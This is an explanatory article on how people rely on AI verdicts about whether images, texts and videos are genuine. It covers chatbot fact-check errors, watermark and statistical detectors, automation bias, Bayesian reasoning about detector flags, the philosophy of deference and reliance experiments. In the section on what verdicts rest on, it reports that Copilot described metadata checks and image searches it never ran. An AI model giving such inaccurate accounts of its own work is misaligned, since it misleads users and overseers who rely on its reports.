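# How people rely on AI verdicts about what is real, true or trustworthy

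## What is an AI authenticity verdict, and what does it mean to rely on one well?

An AI authenticity verdict is an AI system's output on whether an item is genuine, true, honest or safe. The item may be a photograph, an essay, a claim in the news, a person's statement or a text message. The verdict may be a label such as "AI-generated", a percentage score, or a sentence in a chat. Psychologists and computer scientists study when people follow these verdicts, when they ignore them, and whether they end up judging better than they would have alone. Much of their vocabulary comes from older research on pilots and cockpit computers.

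In a typical case, someone sees a striking picture online, pastes it into a chatbot and asks whether it is real. One such picture in 2026 appeared to show a cabin window on a Ryanair flight on which a passenger was nearly sucked out. It was AI-generated, but when Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about it, most answered that it was real.

The question belonged to a trial in which Full Fact's reporters put neutrally worded questions to Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT just before publishing each fact-check. They counted 39 major errors in the first five months. Some were errors in the opposite direction. One Gemini model said real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated, and gave the same answer after Full Fact had published its article. Google objected that the charity had used out-of-date models through a developer channel,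 and said the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. OpenAI also said the test did not match the ordinary ChatGPT experience, and that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the picture files. Both objections matter for estimating how often an ordinary user would meet such errors. Full Fact also did not say how many questions it asked in total, so the 39 errors cannot be converted into an error rate.

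Asking a second chatbot whether an image is real may only produce a contradictory verdict, and the user then needs to know what each verdict is based on. After a stabbing on a train in Huntingdon, an X user asked Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, about an AI-generated image of the scene. Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train attack* reports that Grok called it a genuine photo and repeated this verdict when a user asked why ChatGPT had said the opposite. In a later reply to another user, Grok identified the image as AI-made.

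### What the verdicts rest on

A chatbot fact-check usually rests on a language model's inference from what it can describe and find. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) reports a test in which Columbia University's Tow Center gave seven chatbots ten genuine news photographs. A reverse image search turns a picture into a digital fingerprint and looks for matches, but most of the chatbots put the picture into words, searched the web with those words, and refined the search until they reached an answer. An early mistake therefore carries through to the answer. Given a press photo of the 2024 floods in Valencia, Grok gave too much weight to a T-shirt reading "Venice Beach" and placed the scene in Venice, Italy. Only 14 of 280 answers got the place, date and photographer right, and every model called at least one of the real photos AI-generated. The explanations also didn't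 reliably show how a model had reached its answer. Copilot described metadata checks and image searches that it had never run. GPT-5, the newest model in the test, did best, partly because it sometimes ran a real reverse image search.

Watermark and provenance checks rely on a mark left by the generating tool. Google's SynthID embeds an imperceptible signal in a picture, video or audio file as an AI tool produces it, and a matching program later tests for that signal. C2PA Content Credentials, which IT Brief New Zealand describes as an industry standard, attach a record of how someone created and edited a file. Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, announced that Google had opened its SynthID detector to the general public on 7 October 2026. The detector reads marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple to follow. Simons (2026), in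 *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, writes that finding a mark "almost guarantees" that AI generated the file. Finding none proves much less, since the file may come from a tool that leaves no readable mark. OpenAI's own checker therefore reports a negative result as "no supported signal" and does not claim that the file is authentic.

Statistical detectors need no mark. Their developers train a program on many examples of AI-made and human-made content, and the program scores a new item by how closely it resembles each group. A threshold turns the score into a label. Lie-detection models similarly learn from statements or recordings that researchers have labelled truthful or deceptive, then classify a new speaker. Scam warnings come from software that compares messages, calls, links and senders with known fraud patterns. Unlike with the tools above, the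 user usually doesn't request a check and sees a warning only if the software flags something.

These categories can be hard to tell apart in practice. *AI's blind spot* (Eugenio, Romero and Chopra, November 2025) reports that Filipinos asked Google's AI Mode about a photograph that appeared to show Elizaldy Co, a former lawmaker facing corruption charges, in Portugal. AI Mode's answer was that the photograph was authentic, but a web developer had made it "for fun" with Google's own image generator. Google has since announced watermark checks for AI Mode, and the Gemini app already runs one when a user uploads an image and asks about its origin. *Google Expands AI Verification Tools Across Gemini, Search, Chrome, and Pixel* (Windows Report) reports that this check has been used more than 50 million times. The same question may now return either a watermark reading or a language model's guess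 based on how the image looks. Users have good reason to trust a detected watermark far more than a guess, but the answer has to make clear which one they got.

### Why people ask

Many people ask for these verdicts. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the Digital Forensic Research Lab, which studies online disinformation, analyzed more than 100,000 posts in which X users asked Grok about the Israel–Iran war during its first three days. The obvious reason to ask is that people cannot tell for themselves what is real or true, and the evidence mostly supports this.

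Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-generated content from human work without help. In 17 of them, covering 2,285 people, the original researchers doubted that participants did better than guessing. Ramos drew 34 accuracy estimates from the studies, and only eight were clearly above 50%, the score expected from guessing when half the items are AI-generated. Text was hardest, with two of 24 estimates clearly above 50%, compared with three of seven for images. Voice was a partial exception, as all three estimates were above chance and one group of Korean listeners classified 75.4% of voices correctly.

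The review probably somewhat understates people's accuracy. Ramos calculated the margin of error from the number of judges in each study, so a very small study could not show accuracy reliably above 50%, however well its judges did. Two raters of applications to a physical therapy programme spotted AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but their result is still not among the eight. The search also covered a single database, and Ramos screened only the 1,200 most relevant of 22,541 records. Still, people rarely performed strongly in the larger studies of text and images, and the judges were often professionals, including surgeons, lecturers and admissions readers.

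Suspicion seems to help people detect AI. In one of the reviewed studies, of 21 women, those who knew beforehand that their conversation partner might be a chatbot identified it 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't. Few people are that suspicious when they read a news feed.

People also overrate themselves. Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling the Mind Twice*, showed 110 people two sets of 40 videos, half of them deepfakes. Participants judged 63.3% of the first set and 59.5% of the second correctly, and their confidence was about 12 points higher than their accuracy. Automatic detectors had scored between 87.5% and 97.5% on the first set. This comparison slightly favours the detectors, because both sets come from well-known research collections and a detector can do much worse on fakes from a generator it wasn't trained on. Even so, it will often be sensible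 to trust a good detector over one's own eyes. But someone who cannot spot a fake unaided is also badly placed to notice when the detector is wrong.

### Automation bias

Researchers first encountered this problem in cockpits and control rooms. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley reviewed how people work with automated systems and named two opposite failures. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to stop monitoring or to make bad decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped. False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they often happen because designers ignored how rare the event was (its base rate). Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give an example of each failure. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in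 some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of checking for oneself. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in an experiment published in 1999, and Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students each completed eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and responded when a gauge went into its red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right.

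The aid was designed to fail on twelve of the 100 events. On six of these it gave no prompt, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Missing a problem because an automated system did not flag it is called an error of omission. On the other six, the aid recommended something that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed the bad recommendation an average of 3.92 times. Acting on a wrong automated output is called an error of commission. Only one student with the aid made no commission errors, and nearly a quarter made all six.

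Poor information cannot explain this, since a perfect source was on the same screen and every student with the aid later recalled that the source was accurate. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), Skitka's explanations were that people take the path of least effort, work less hard when they share a task, feel less responsible for the outcome, and treat the computer as an authority. The magazine also suggested that a pilot who has not followed events closely may doubt himself before he doubts the machine. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Someone checking a photograph is usually worse off than the students were, because they have no guaranteed gauge to check the verdict against.

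Later work has found the same pattern in other fields, especially medicine. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), 120 medical students wrote simulated prescriptions with the help of software alerts. In simple cases, they missed 38.3% fewer prescribing errors with correct alerts than with no support, and 33.3% more with incorrect decision support. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On the wrong ones, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%. Because the AI was simulated and had a high error rate, these figures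 show how readers respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, but do not predict what happens in a clinic.

The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is the broadest current summary. It concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools and that evidence for it in work with generative AI has accumulated over the past year, but that its size and persistence vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. It highlights a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, and also when they viewed AI more favourably. The role of effort fits Skitka's least-effort account.

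### Following, overriding and getting it right

People can rely badly on a verdict by following it when it is wrong (overreliance, which includes automation bias) or by rejecting it when it is right (underreliance). Appropriate reliance, the goal that Lee and See set for designers, means following verdicts when they are right and overriding them when they are wrong. The percentages in this table come from *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a 2025 experiment in which an automated aid called Caskade advised people which way to manoeuvre.

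| | Person follows the verdict | Person overrides the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict is right** | Appropriate reliance (75.3%) | Underreliance (24.7%) |
| **Verdict is wrong** | Overreliance (56.6%) | Appropriate reliance (43.4%) |

Each row adds up to 100%. The participants were somewhat discriminating, because they accepted good advice more often than bad. But they still accepted more than half of the bad advice and rejected a quarter of the good.

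The table also shows why agreement with the AI is a poor measure of how well someone relies on it. Suppose people with these habits sorted pictures into real and fake with the help of a verdict that is right 90% of the time. They would be correct on about 72% of the pictures (0.9 × 75.3% plus 0.1 × 43.4%). Someone who accepted every verdict would be correct on 90%, despite overrelying on the AI every time it was wrong. If the verdict were right only half the time, the more selective people would do better, with about 59% correct against 50%. The two strategies do equally well when the verdict is right roughly 64% of the time. A high rate of agreement can therefore be wise or foolish depending on how accurate the system is, and a study that reports only agreement can't show which it is.

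People's stated trust in an aid can conflict with how much they rely on it. Skitka's students estimated that the aid's directives were correct about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they followed most of its wrong directives. In simulated flights that Aviation Today describes, virtually all the professional pilots shut down an engine in response to a false fire message, although the experimenters had reminded them of five other indicators they could consult. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

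Final accuracy matters most to the person asking, and it can improve even when automation bias is present. Over all 100 events, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 on average and students without it to 83.68. The aid's help on the 88 events it handled properly outweighed the harm on the 12 where it failed. If it had failed often enough and the students had followed it just as readily, the harm would have outweighed the help.

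## How far should a single verdict change your mind?

Someone given a verdict wants to know the chance that this particular picture or essay is fake. Developers rarely publish that number, because it depends on more than the detector. They usually publish the detector's sensitivity, which is the share of fake items it flags, and its false positive rate, which is the share of genuine items it flags by mistake. Calculating the chance that a flagged item is fake (the positive predictive value) also requires the base rate, which is the share of fakes among the items people are checking.

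### From a flag to a probability

Suppose a detector checks N items, with base rate b, sensitivity s and false positive rate f. There are N × b fakes, and the detector flags N × b × s of them. There are N × (1 − b) genuine items, and it wrongly flags N × (1 − b) × f of those. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags cancels out N and leaves Bayes' rule for this case:

positive predictive value = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

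In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) imagines 10,000 essays, 1% of them AI-written, and a detector that catches 95% of AI-written essays but wrongly flags 5% of human ones. It would flag 95 of the 100 AI-written essays and 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so only 95 of its 590 flags (16%) would be correct. If half of the essays were AI-written, the same detector would flag 4,750 AI-written essays and 250 human ones, and 95% of its flags would be correct.

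The calculation is quicker in odds. The likelihood ratio of a flag is s divided by f, which here is 19, so the detector is 19 times as likely to flag a fake as a genuine item. Multiplying the odds before the verdict by this ratio gives the odds after it. With a 1% base rate, the odds that an item is fake rise from 1:99 to 19:99, which is 16% again. The flag is strong evidence, but the probability stays low because so few items are fake to begin with.

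Schnell points out that a score such as "98% AI" may be something other than the probability that a text is AI-written, such as the fraction of sentences that look AI-written, a rank within some reference collection, or a raw model score rescaled to a percentage. Even if it is a probability, it applies to the mix of items on which the developers calibrated it. If that mix was half AI and half human, a score of 98% means that the evidence moved even odds to 98 to 2, a likelihood ratio of 49. For a teacher whose students submit AI-written work 1% of the time, the same evidence gives odds of 49 to 99, or a probability of about 33%.

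Base rates differ a lot between settings and can change fast. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran the commercial detector GPTZero on the essays of 7,462 applicants to an American master's program. It flagged almost none from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT. In the 2025 cycle, 56% of applicants had submitted at least one essay that was probably mostly AI-generated. A flag that would almost certainly have been a false alarm in 2021 was good evidence four years later. The rate was 69% among international applicants and 39% among domestic ones, so by Bayes' rule a flagged essay is somewhat more likely to be AI-generated if the applicant is international. Many people will think it unfair to judge the same flag differently for the two groups. With the imaginary detector above, the probabilities are 98% and 92%, a small enough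 gap that an admissions office could reasonably ignore it.

The same arithmetic applies to an all-clear. Suppose a detector catches 60% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine items. If half of 10,000 items are fake, it misses 2,000 fakes and clears 4,750 genuine items, so a cleared item still has about a 30% chance of being fake. If only 1% are fake, it misses 40 and clears 9,405 genuine items, so the chance is about 0.4%. That chance is low mainly because the item was already 99% likely to be genuine before anyone checked it. In both cases, the all-clear cuts the odds of a fake by a little more than half.

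Better engineering can raise a likelihood ratio only up to a limit. If a person and a model could both have written a text, reading it cannot settle which of them did. Schnell shows that when half the items are AI-written, the lowest average error any detector can reach is half the overlap between the two sources. The overlap is the extent to which they produce the same texts equally often. Certainty that a text is AI-written would require that no human could have written it. A longer text usually gives the detector more evidence, and asking who wrote a single word or short phrase is close to meaningless.

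### How accurate detectors are now

Text detectors have improved a great deal. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven popular detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of them as AI-written. But Isley and colleagues found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants more often, though the company gave them free access to its tool.

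*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest current test of detecting AI text, with 36,427 documents averaging about 750 words. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model given only a written prompt, each caught 97% of the texts that AI had written entirely. Out of 9,687 English texts by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. In March, Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, wrote that asking a chatbot whether AI wrote an essay was highly unreliable. That was true of older models, such as GPT-4o from 2024, which scored 55% at identifying who wrote the prose, but it is no longer true of the best ones.

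One of the co-authors works at Pangram and another at Google DeepMind, so this test is not fully independent of the companies that did well in it. Outside researchers have found much the same for Pangram. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 control web pages, and it wrongly flagged two, while an open model wrongly flagged 1,593. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), neither Pangram nor GPTZero made a mistake on 200 human and 200 AI texts, although with only 200 texts of each kind, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranked Pangram first and GPTZero second among seven detectors. Originality.ai, another commercial product, caught more AI text but also flagged more human text.

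These results are for whole documents, mostly in English, each from a single source. Pangram caught only 70.8% of the non-English AI texts in the web study. When a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or polished the prose, Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 78.6%. Part of that drop comes from a disputed definition, since the benchmark counts even very light AI editing as AI prose. Hao thinks no generally applicable method can reliably identify text of mixed origin. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) points out that Pangram's own documentation lists AI translations as out of scope.

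AI-text detectors are less reliable on short text. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) tested three freely available detectors on passages of 10 to 200 tokens (a token is about three-quarters of an English word). None caught 80% of the AI text at any of those lengths, and one would need about 1,100 tokens, or 800 words, to do so. The Binoculars detector, with its threshold set on 200-token passages, wrongly flagged 29% of 10-token human passages. The paper did not test Pangram or GPTZero, which may do better, but a verdict on a social media post or a product review deserves much less weight than one on an essay.

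For images, the gap between developers' figures and outside tests is much larger. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), a developer's account of its own system, reports a balanced accuracy of 96.6% across 21 image generators. Balanced accuracy averages the share of fakes and the share of genuine items that a detector gets right, so guessing scores 50%. For *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026), Yu, Zhang and colleagues collected 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online, often in support of false claims, along with 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. The best of 24 systems, Gemini 3.8 Flash, reached 79%. Ten programs built to classify images averaged 58%. One of these, which Yu and colleagues had trained, averaged 95% on eight earlier benchmarks but 61% on this one.

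Two other recent tests support this. *AIGI-26* (2026) found that most of 15 published image detectors, used in their original form, did little better than guessing on images from modern generators, and three missed almost every fake. *REALIS* (2026) found that the AUC of off-the-shelf detectors fell from 0.72 to 0.54 under harder conditions. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random fake a more suspicious score than a random genuine item, so 0.5 is guessing. People who build benchmarks have a reason to look for hard cases, and Yu and colleagues could include only fakes that someone had already exposed. But people also tend to paste hard cases into a checker.

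The scores above are for pictures without their surrounding text, but most general-purpose models, including Gemini, catch more fakes when they can see that text too. When Yu and colleagues cropped captions and other material out of 126 posts, GPT-5.6 Sol's detection rate on those images fell from 62% to 34%. World knowledge also helps. Kimi K3 correctly flagged a fake picture of the Hollywood sign in a wildfire partly because the sign had survived the fire.

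Detectors do worst on video in most independent tests. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested them on 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies and 16,056 generated ones. Seven traditional detectors, which had AUCs of 68% to 99% on public benchmarks, averaged between 44% and 57% on these clips, depending on the generator. Models specially trained to detect AI video caught 46% of the fakes. Those models caught only 1.4% after the team simulated the effects of sharing on social media. *Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for a new detector, which kept an average AUC above 92% under strong compression. However, its developers ran that test themselves, and compressing a file is milder than a full simulation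 of sharing.

Accuracy at spotting fake faces also differs between photographs and video. Science News' *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos* describes an experiment from January 2026 in which two algorithms classified 97% and 79% of face photographs correctly, while people did no better than chance. On short videos of people talking, the algorithms did no better than chance and people were right 63% of the time.

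Under Bayes' rule, the published rates give very different estimates of how far a single verdict should change your mind. The second row uses the rate at which Gemini 4 Carbon flagged recent news articles that Pangram had labelled human, though some of those articles may have been AI-written.

| Detector and test | Fakes flagged | Genuine items flagged | Flagged item is fake (1% base rate) | Flagged item is fake (50% base rate) | Cleared item is fake (50% base rate) |
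|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, whole texts (Desai and colleagues) | 97% | 0.01% | 99% | over 99.9% | 3% |
| The same, with the false positive rate from recent news | 97% | 0.5% | 66% | 99.5% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, circulating images (Yu and colleagues) | 60% | 1.6% | 28% | 97% | 29% |
| B-Free, the best dedicated image classifier in that test | 36% | 3.1% | 10% | 92% | 40% |
| FakeVLM, a specialist image model in that test | 67% | 50% | 1% | 57% | 40% |

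The 99% in the first row is uncertain because it is based on a single false flag. If the true false positive rate were five times higher, the figure would be about 95%, which is still far better than any figure in the image rows. An all-clear from any of these systems leaves a lot of doubt about an image.

### Second opinions

Checking a doubtful verdict with a second detector helps less if the two detectors make the same mistakes. Suppose both have 95% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate. Of Schnell's 590 flagged essays, 95 were AI-written and 495 were human. If the detectors' mistakes were independent, the second would flag about 90 of the AI-written essays and only 25 of the human ones. An essay flagged by both would then have a 78% chance of being AI-written, up from 16% after one flag. If the second detector instead repeated half of the first one's false positives, it would flag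 248 of the human essays, and the chance would be only 27%. If it repeated all of them, the second flag would add nothing.

Detectors often make the same mistakes. In the 2023 experiment on non-native speakers, all seven detectors flagged the same 18 essays as AI-written. Given their average error rate, independent mistakes would have produced about three such essays at most. The likely cause is perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Several early detectors treated predictable prose as a sign of AI, and careful writers in a second language often write that way. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the same essays, the average rate of flags fell from 61.3% to 11.6%, so AI help made the essays look more human. Images have the same problem today. At least three-quarters of the systems answered "real" on 37% of the AI images that Yu and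 colleagues collected. If the systems had made independent mistakes at the reported rates, that would have happened on roughly 12%.

A different kind of detector can still help a lot. Pangram flagged none of the 1,593 web pages that the open model had wrongly flagged. Disagreement between detectors is also useful, because it shows that at least one is wrong. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 news articles that an earlier version of Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero agreed with 490 of the human labels but only 392 of the AI ones. Nobody knew the true origin of these articles, so the comparison cannot show which detector was right about the other 108 AI labels. A watermark check or the original photograph would usually be a better second opinion than another detector that looks for the same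 patterns.

### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

A person's own judgement is also a second opinion, and philosophers disagree about whether it should count once an expert has spoken. The debate is mostly about human experts, but it carries over easily to AI. According to a review of her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities.

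Zagzebski argues that an authority's word should replace one's own reasons, a view known as preemption. As Lackey explains in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018), the person still has those reasons but should no longer weigh them. A driver who accepts the authority of the law stops at a red light without weighing the law against her hurry. On the rival total-evidence view, the expert's word is one more piece of evidence, perhaps a very strong one, to be weighed with the rest.

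The main argument for preemption comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz and is based on track records. Suppose an expert is right more often than I am, and I give her opinion extra weight but sometimes still overrule it. I make mistakes at her rate when I follow her and at my own higher rate when I overrule her, so I would do better never to overrule her. Zagzebski adds an experiment in which a green light flashes 75% of the time. Rats always bet on green and are right 75% of the time. People bet on green three times in four, which makes them right only 62.5% of the time. The Caskade figures in the previous section show the same pattern, because people who picked and chose among verdicts that were 90% accurate would have been right 72% of the time.

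Lackey objects that preemption can make a cult's beliefs rational, because a member may sincerely judge that the group is a better guide than her own thinking. It also leaves people unable to reject absurd advice. If a trusted pastor tells a woman that women are morally inferior to men, preemption removes the evidence she would need to do so. Zagzebski answers that an outrageous claim can make a person stop regarding the speaker as an authority. Lackey replies that noticing the claim is outrageous already involves weighing it against what one knows. Preemption also gives no guidance when two authorities disagree. Someone who has relied entirely on an authority and later loses faith in it has collected no evidence of her own to fall back on.

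She also thinks the track-record argument proves less than it seems to. People could do as well as the rats without discarding anything, by giving the expert so much weight that the expert's view always prevails. They could do even better by following the expert except when they know, or are certain, that the expert is wrong.

Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, defends a narrower version of preemption. An expert has normally considered the layperson's evidence already, so a layperson who adds it again counts it twice and moves away from the better-informed judgement. This holds only if she has no reason to think she knows something relevant that the expert doesn't. She can also still rely on reasons from outside the expert's field, which is why a patient in pain can reject a doctor's statement that she feels none. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, answers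 Lackey's other points. He argues that if the layperson gives her own evidence any weight, her confidence will differ at least slightly from the expert's, and that the exception for certainty fails because laypeople are often certain and wrong.

That last disagreement depends partly on how often people are right when they feel certain. Suppose an AI's verdicts are right 90% of the time, and a person uses her own judgement on the one item in ten where she feels certain. If she is right on 99% of those items, her overall accuracy rises to 90.9%. If she is right on only 60%, it falls to 87%. She could lose more than she could gain, and the evidence that people are overconfident about deepfakes favours Hexsel. Using her own judgement still makes sense when her certainty comes from something solid, such as having taken the photograph.

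In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) accepts that some AI systems are epistemic authorities but argues that preemption is riskier with them than with human experts. Users may assume that a system with a good record has already considered their reasons, and a machine shows none of the hesitation or visible incoherence that warns us about a human expert. He proposes that users defer by default, but withhold or revisit that deference when the question lies outside the system's validated domain, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or they have independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider. A ten-word message would fall outside the validated domain, and knowing that the Hollywood sign survived the fire could count as independent evidence.

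Lange calls this a total-evidence view, but his last condition is nearly the same as Grundmann's, since both let a person use evidence that the verdict doesn't reflect. The two sides still disagree about cases in which a person and a detector examine the same picture and make independent mistakes. Suppose that half of the pictures are fake, that the verdict is right 90% of the time, and that the person alone is right 70% of the time. The 70% figure is realistic for essays. When Isley and colleagues asked admissions officers to guess which essays were AI-written, GPTZero agreed with about 70% of their guesses.

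When the verdict is "fake", Bayes' rule gives a 95% chance that the picture is fake if the person agrees, and a 79% chance if she thinks it is genuine. A strict preemptionist stays at 90% in both cases. On either view she should answer "fake" both times, so Raz is right that she cannot improve her yes-or-no answers by overruling a better judge, as long as her own judgement is uniformly weaker. But the difference in confidence can matter to someone about to make an accusation, because the verdict is wrong about one time in five when she disagrees with it.

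I think the total-evidence view is right about this case. Grundmann assumes an expert who has weighed all of the layperson's evidence well, and few image detectors come close to that. But adding a verdict to your own evidence works only to the extent that its mistakes are independent of yours. If a chatbot flags a picture because of a caption that the user has also read, counting the caption again is the double counting that worries Grundmann. People and machines can also fall for the same fakes. Liang and colleagues picked out 633 generated clips that all five human reviewers had judged real. On those clips, the seven traditional detectors had an average AUC of 47.5%, and Gemini's balanced accuracy was at most 54.7%. Someone who finds such a clip convincing learns almost nothing when an AI check also passes it.

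## Do people follow AI verdicts on images, video and text when the verdicts are wrong?

In most experiments that measured how AI verdicts change people's minds, people gave up their own answer for a contrary verdict only a fifth to a third of the time. Comparing results on this scale removes much of the apparent conflict between studies that found people accepting bad verdicts about faces and studies that found people ignoring detectors much better than they were. Whether people switched too often or too rarely, by the standard of Bayes' rule, depends mainly on how often the researchers made the AI wrong.

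### Judge, see the verdict, judge again

In the usual experiment, a participant judges an item alone, sees the verdict, and judges again. If the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate the weight on advice, which is how far the answer moved towards the advice as a fraction of the distance it could have moved:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a reader thinks that a person wrote 40% of an article, and ChatGPT estimates 80%. If she changes her answer to 50%, she has moved 10 of the 40 points toward ChatGPT's estimate, so the weight she gives its advice is 0.25. The weight is 0.5 if she changes her answer to 60%, and 1 if she adopts ChatGPT's estimate. It is negative if she moves away from that estimate, and undefined if the estimate matches her first answer.

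With yes-or-no answers, researchers instead count how often people switch when the verdict contradicts them. Some studies show the verdict next to the item without first asking people for their own judgement. Agreement rates in these studies can overstate reliance, because a person who never looks at the verdict will still agree with it some of the time.

People can also change their answers on a second look without any AI. In a study by Hashmi and colleagues, people who reassessed deepfake videos with corrective feedback reversed 28% of their judgements on one set and 33% on the other, sometimes from right to wrong. The feedback must have caused many of these changes, but a study that credits every revision to the AI needs a comparison group that judges twice without seeing a verdict.

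### Verdicts that are right half the time

In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) showed 295 people 80 faces, half real and half synthetic. Each face appeared beside a card with a prediction, attributed to AI for some participants and to humans for the others. The researchers had made up all the predictions, and exactly half were right. They chose faces that between 64% and 84% of people had classified correctly in an earlier study, so the task was difficult but doable.

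Participants agreed with an average of 30.3 of the 40 correct predictions and 17.3 of the 40 incorrect ones. They agreed with 48.4 of the 80 predictions when they thought the source was AI and 46.9 when they thought it was human, which was not a detectable difference. Their overall accuracy was 66%, compared with 67% for people in the earlier study who had no guidance.

The gap between 30.3 and 17.3 doesn't show that people used the guidance strategically, though Pearson and colleagues take it as a sign that they did. Someone who never read the cards and classified 67% of the faces correctly would agree with 67% of the correct predictions and 33% of the incorrect ones, a gap of 34 percentage points. The participants' gap was almost the same, at 33 points. The cards raised agreement by about nine points when they were right and ten when they were wrong, so they influenced people about equally.

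People also misjudged how much they relied on the guidance. Those who said they always used it agreed with only 49.7 of the 80 predictions. They classified 62% of the faces correctly, compared with 70% for those who said they had read the guidance but not used it.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence*, varied what people believed about the detector. They recruited 400 Americans and got 390 valid responses. Each person judged 32 faces with one fictional detector and 32 with another. Zhou and colleagues described one detector as wrongly flagging 3% of real images and the other 30%, but both gave wrong verdicts on half of the faces. Half of the participants first read about deepfakes in a kidnapping case and in cyberbullying, to raise their sense of risk.

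If two detectors catch the same share of fakes, a flag from one with a 3% false-alarm rate is ten times as strong as evidence as a flag from one with a 30% rate. People who were told these rates but had not read the stories accepted only slightly more flags from the 3% detector (59%) than from the 30% detector (53%). When the verdict was "real", they followed the 30% detector more often (74% against 67%), perhaps because they assumed that a detector that flags so many stories would rarely miss a fake. Averaged over both kinds of verdict, they followed each detector about 63% of the time.

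People who had read the stories showed the opposite pattern for flags, accepting 63% of those from the 30% detector and 57% of those from the 3% detector. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people who see a high risk prefer a detector that errs on the side of caution. But the explanation has little support, because people who had read the stories perceived no more risk than the others did (4.78 versus 4.90 on a seven-point scale).

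All of these groups followed "real" verdicts more often than "synthetic" ones. This may be partly because people tend to call faces real whatever the verdict. Pearson and colleagues also observed this tendency, and *Is this real?* reports it for still images that people judged without help.

### ChatGPT, classmates and linguists

*Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024) used text instead of faces, and real answers from ChatGPT instead of invented ones. In 2023 and 2024, 87 students at the University of Osaka each read 30 Japanese news articles. The 2019 model GPT-2 had written all, some or none of each article, and the students estimated what percentage a person had written. They then saw an estimate from GPT-4 or from a fellow student and answered again. Their pay depended partly on how close one randomly chosen answer was to the truth.

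The students gave ChatGPT's estimates an average weight of 0.592 and other students' estimates 0.326, although the two were almost equally accurate. Fu and Hanaki scored accuracy as 100 minus the distance from the true percentage. ChatGPT's estimates scored 72.1 and the other students' 71.9. Always answering 50% would have scored 60.3.

A weight of 0.592 was reasonable here. When two estimates are about equally accurate and their errors are independent, averaging them usually beats choosing one, because some of the errors cancel out. The students who saw ChatGPT's estimates improved from 70.3 to 73.4, which is better than ChatGPT's own score. Those who saw other students' estimates improved less, from 71.3 to 72.7, and probably gave those estimates too little weight. According to a meta-analysis that Fu and Hanaki cite, people on average give advice substantially less weight than their own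 opinion.

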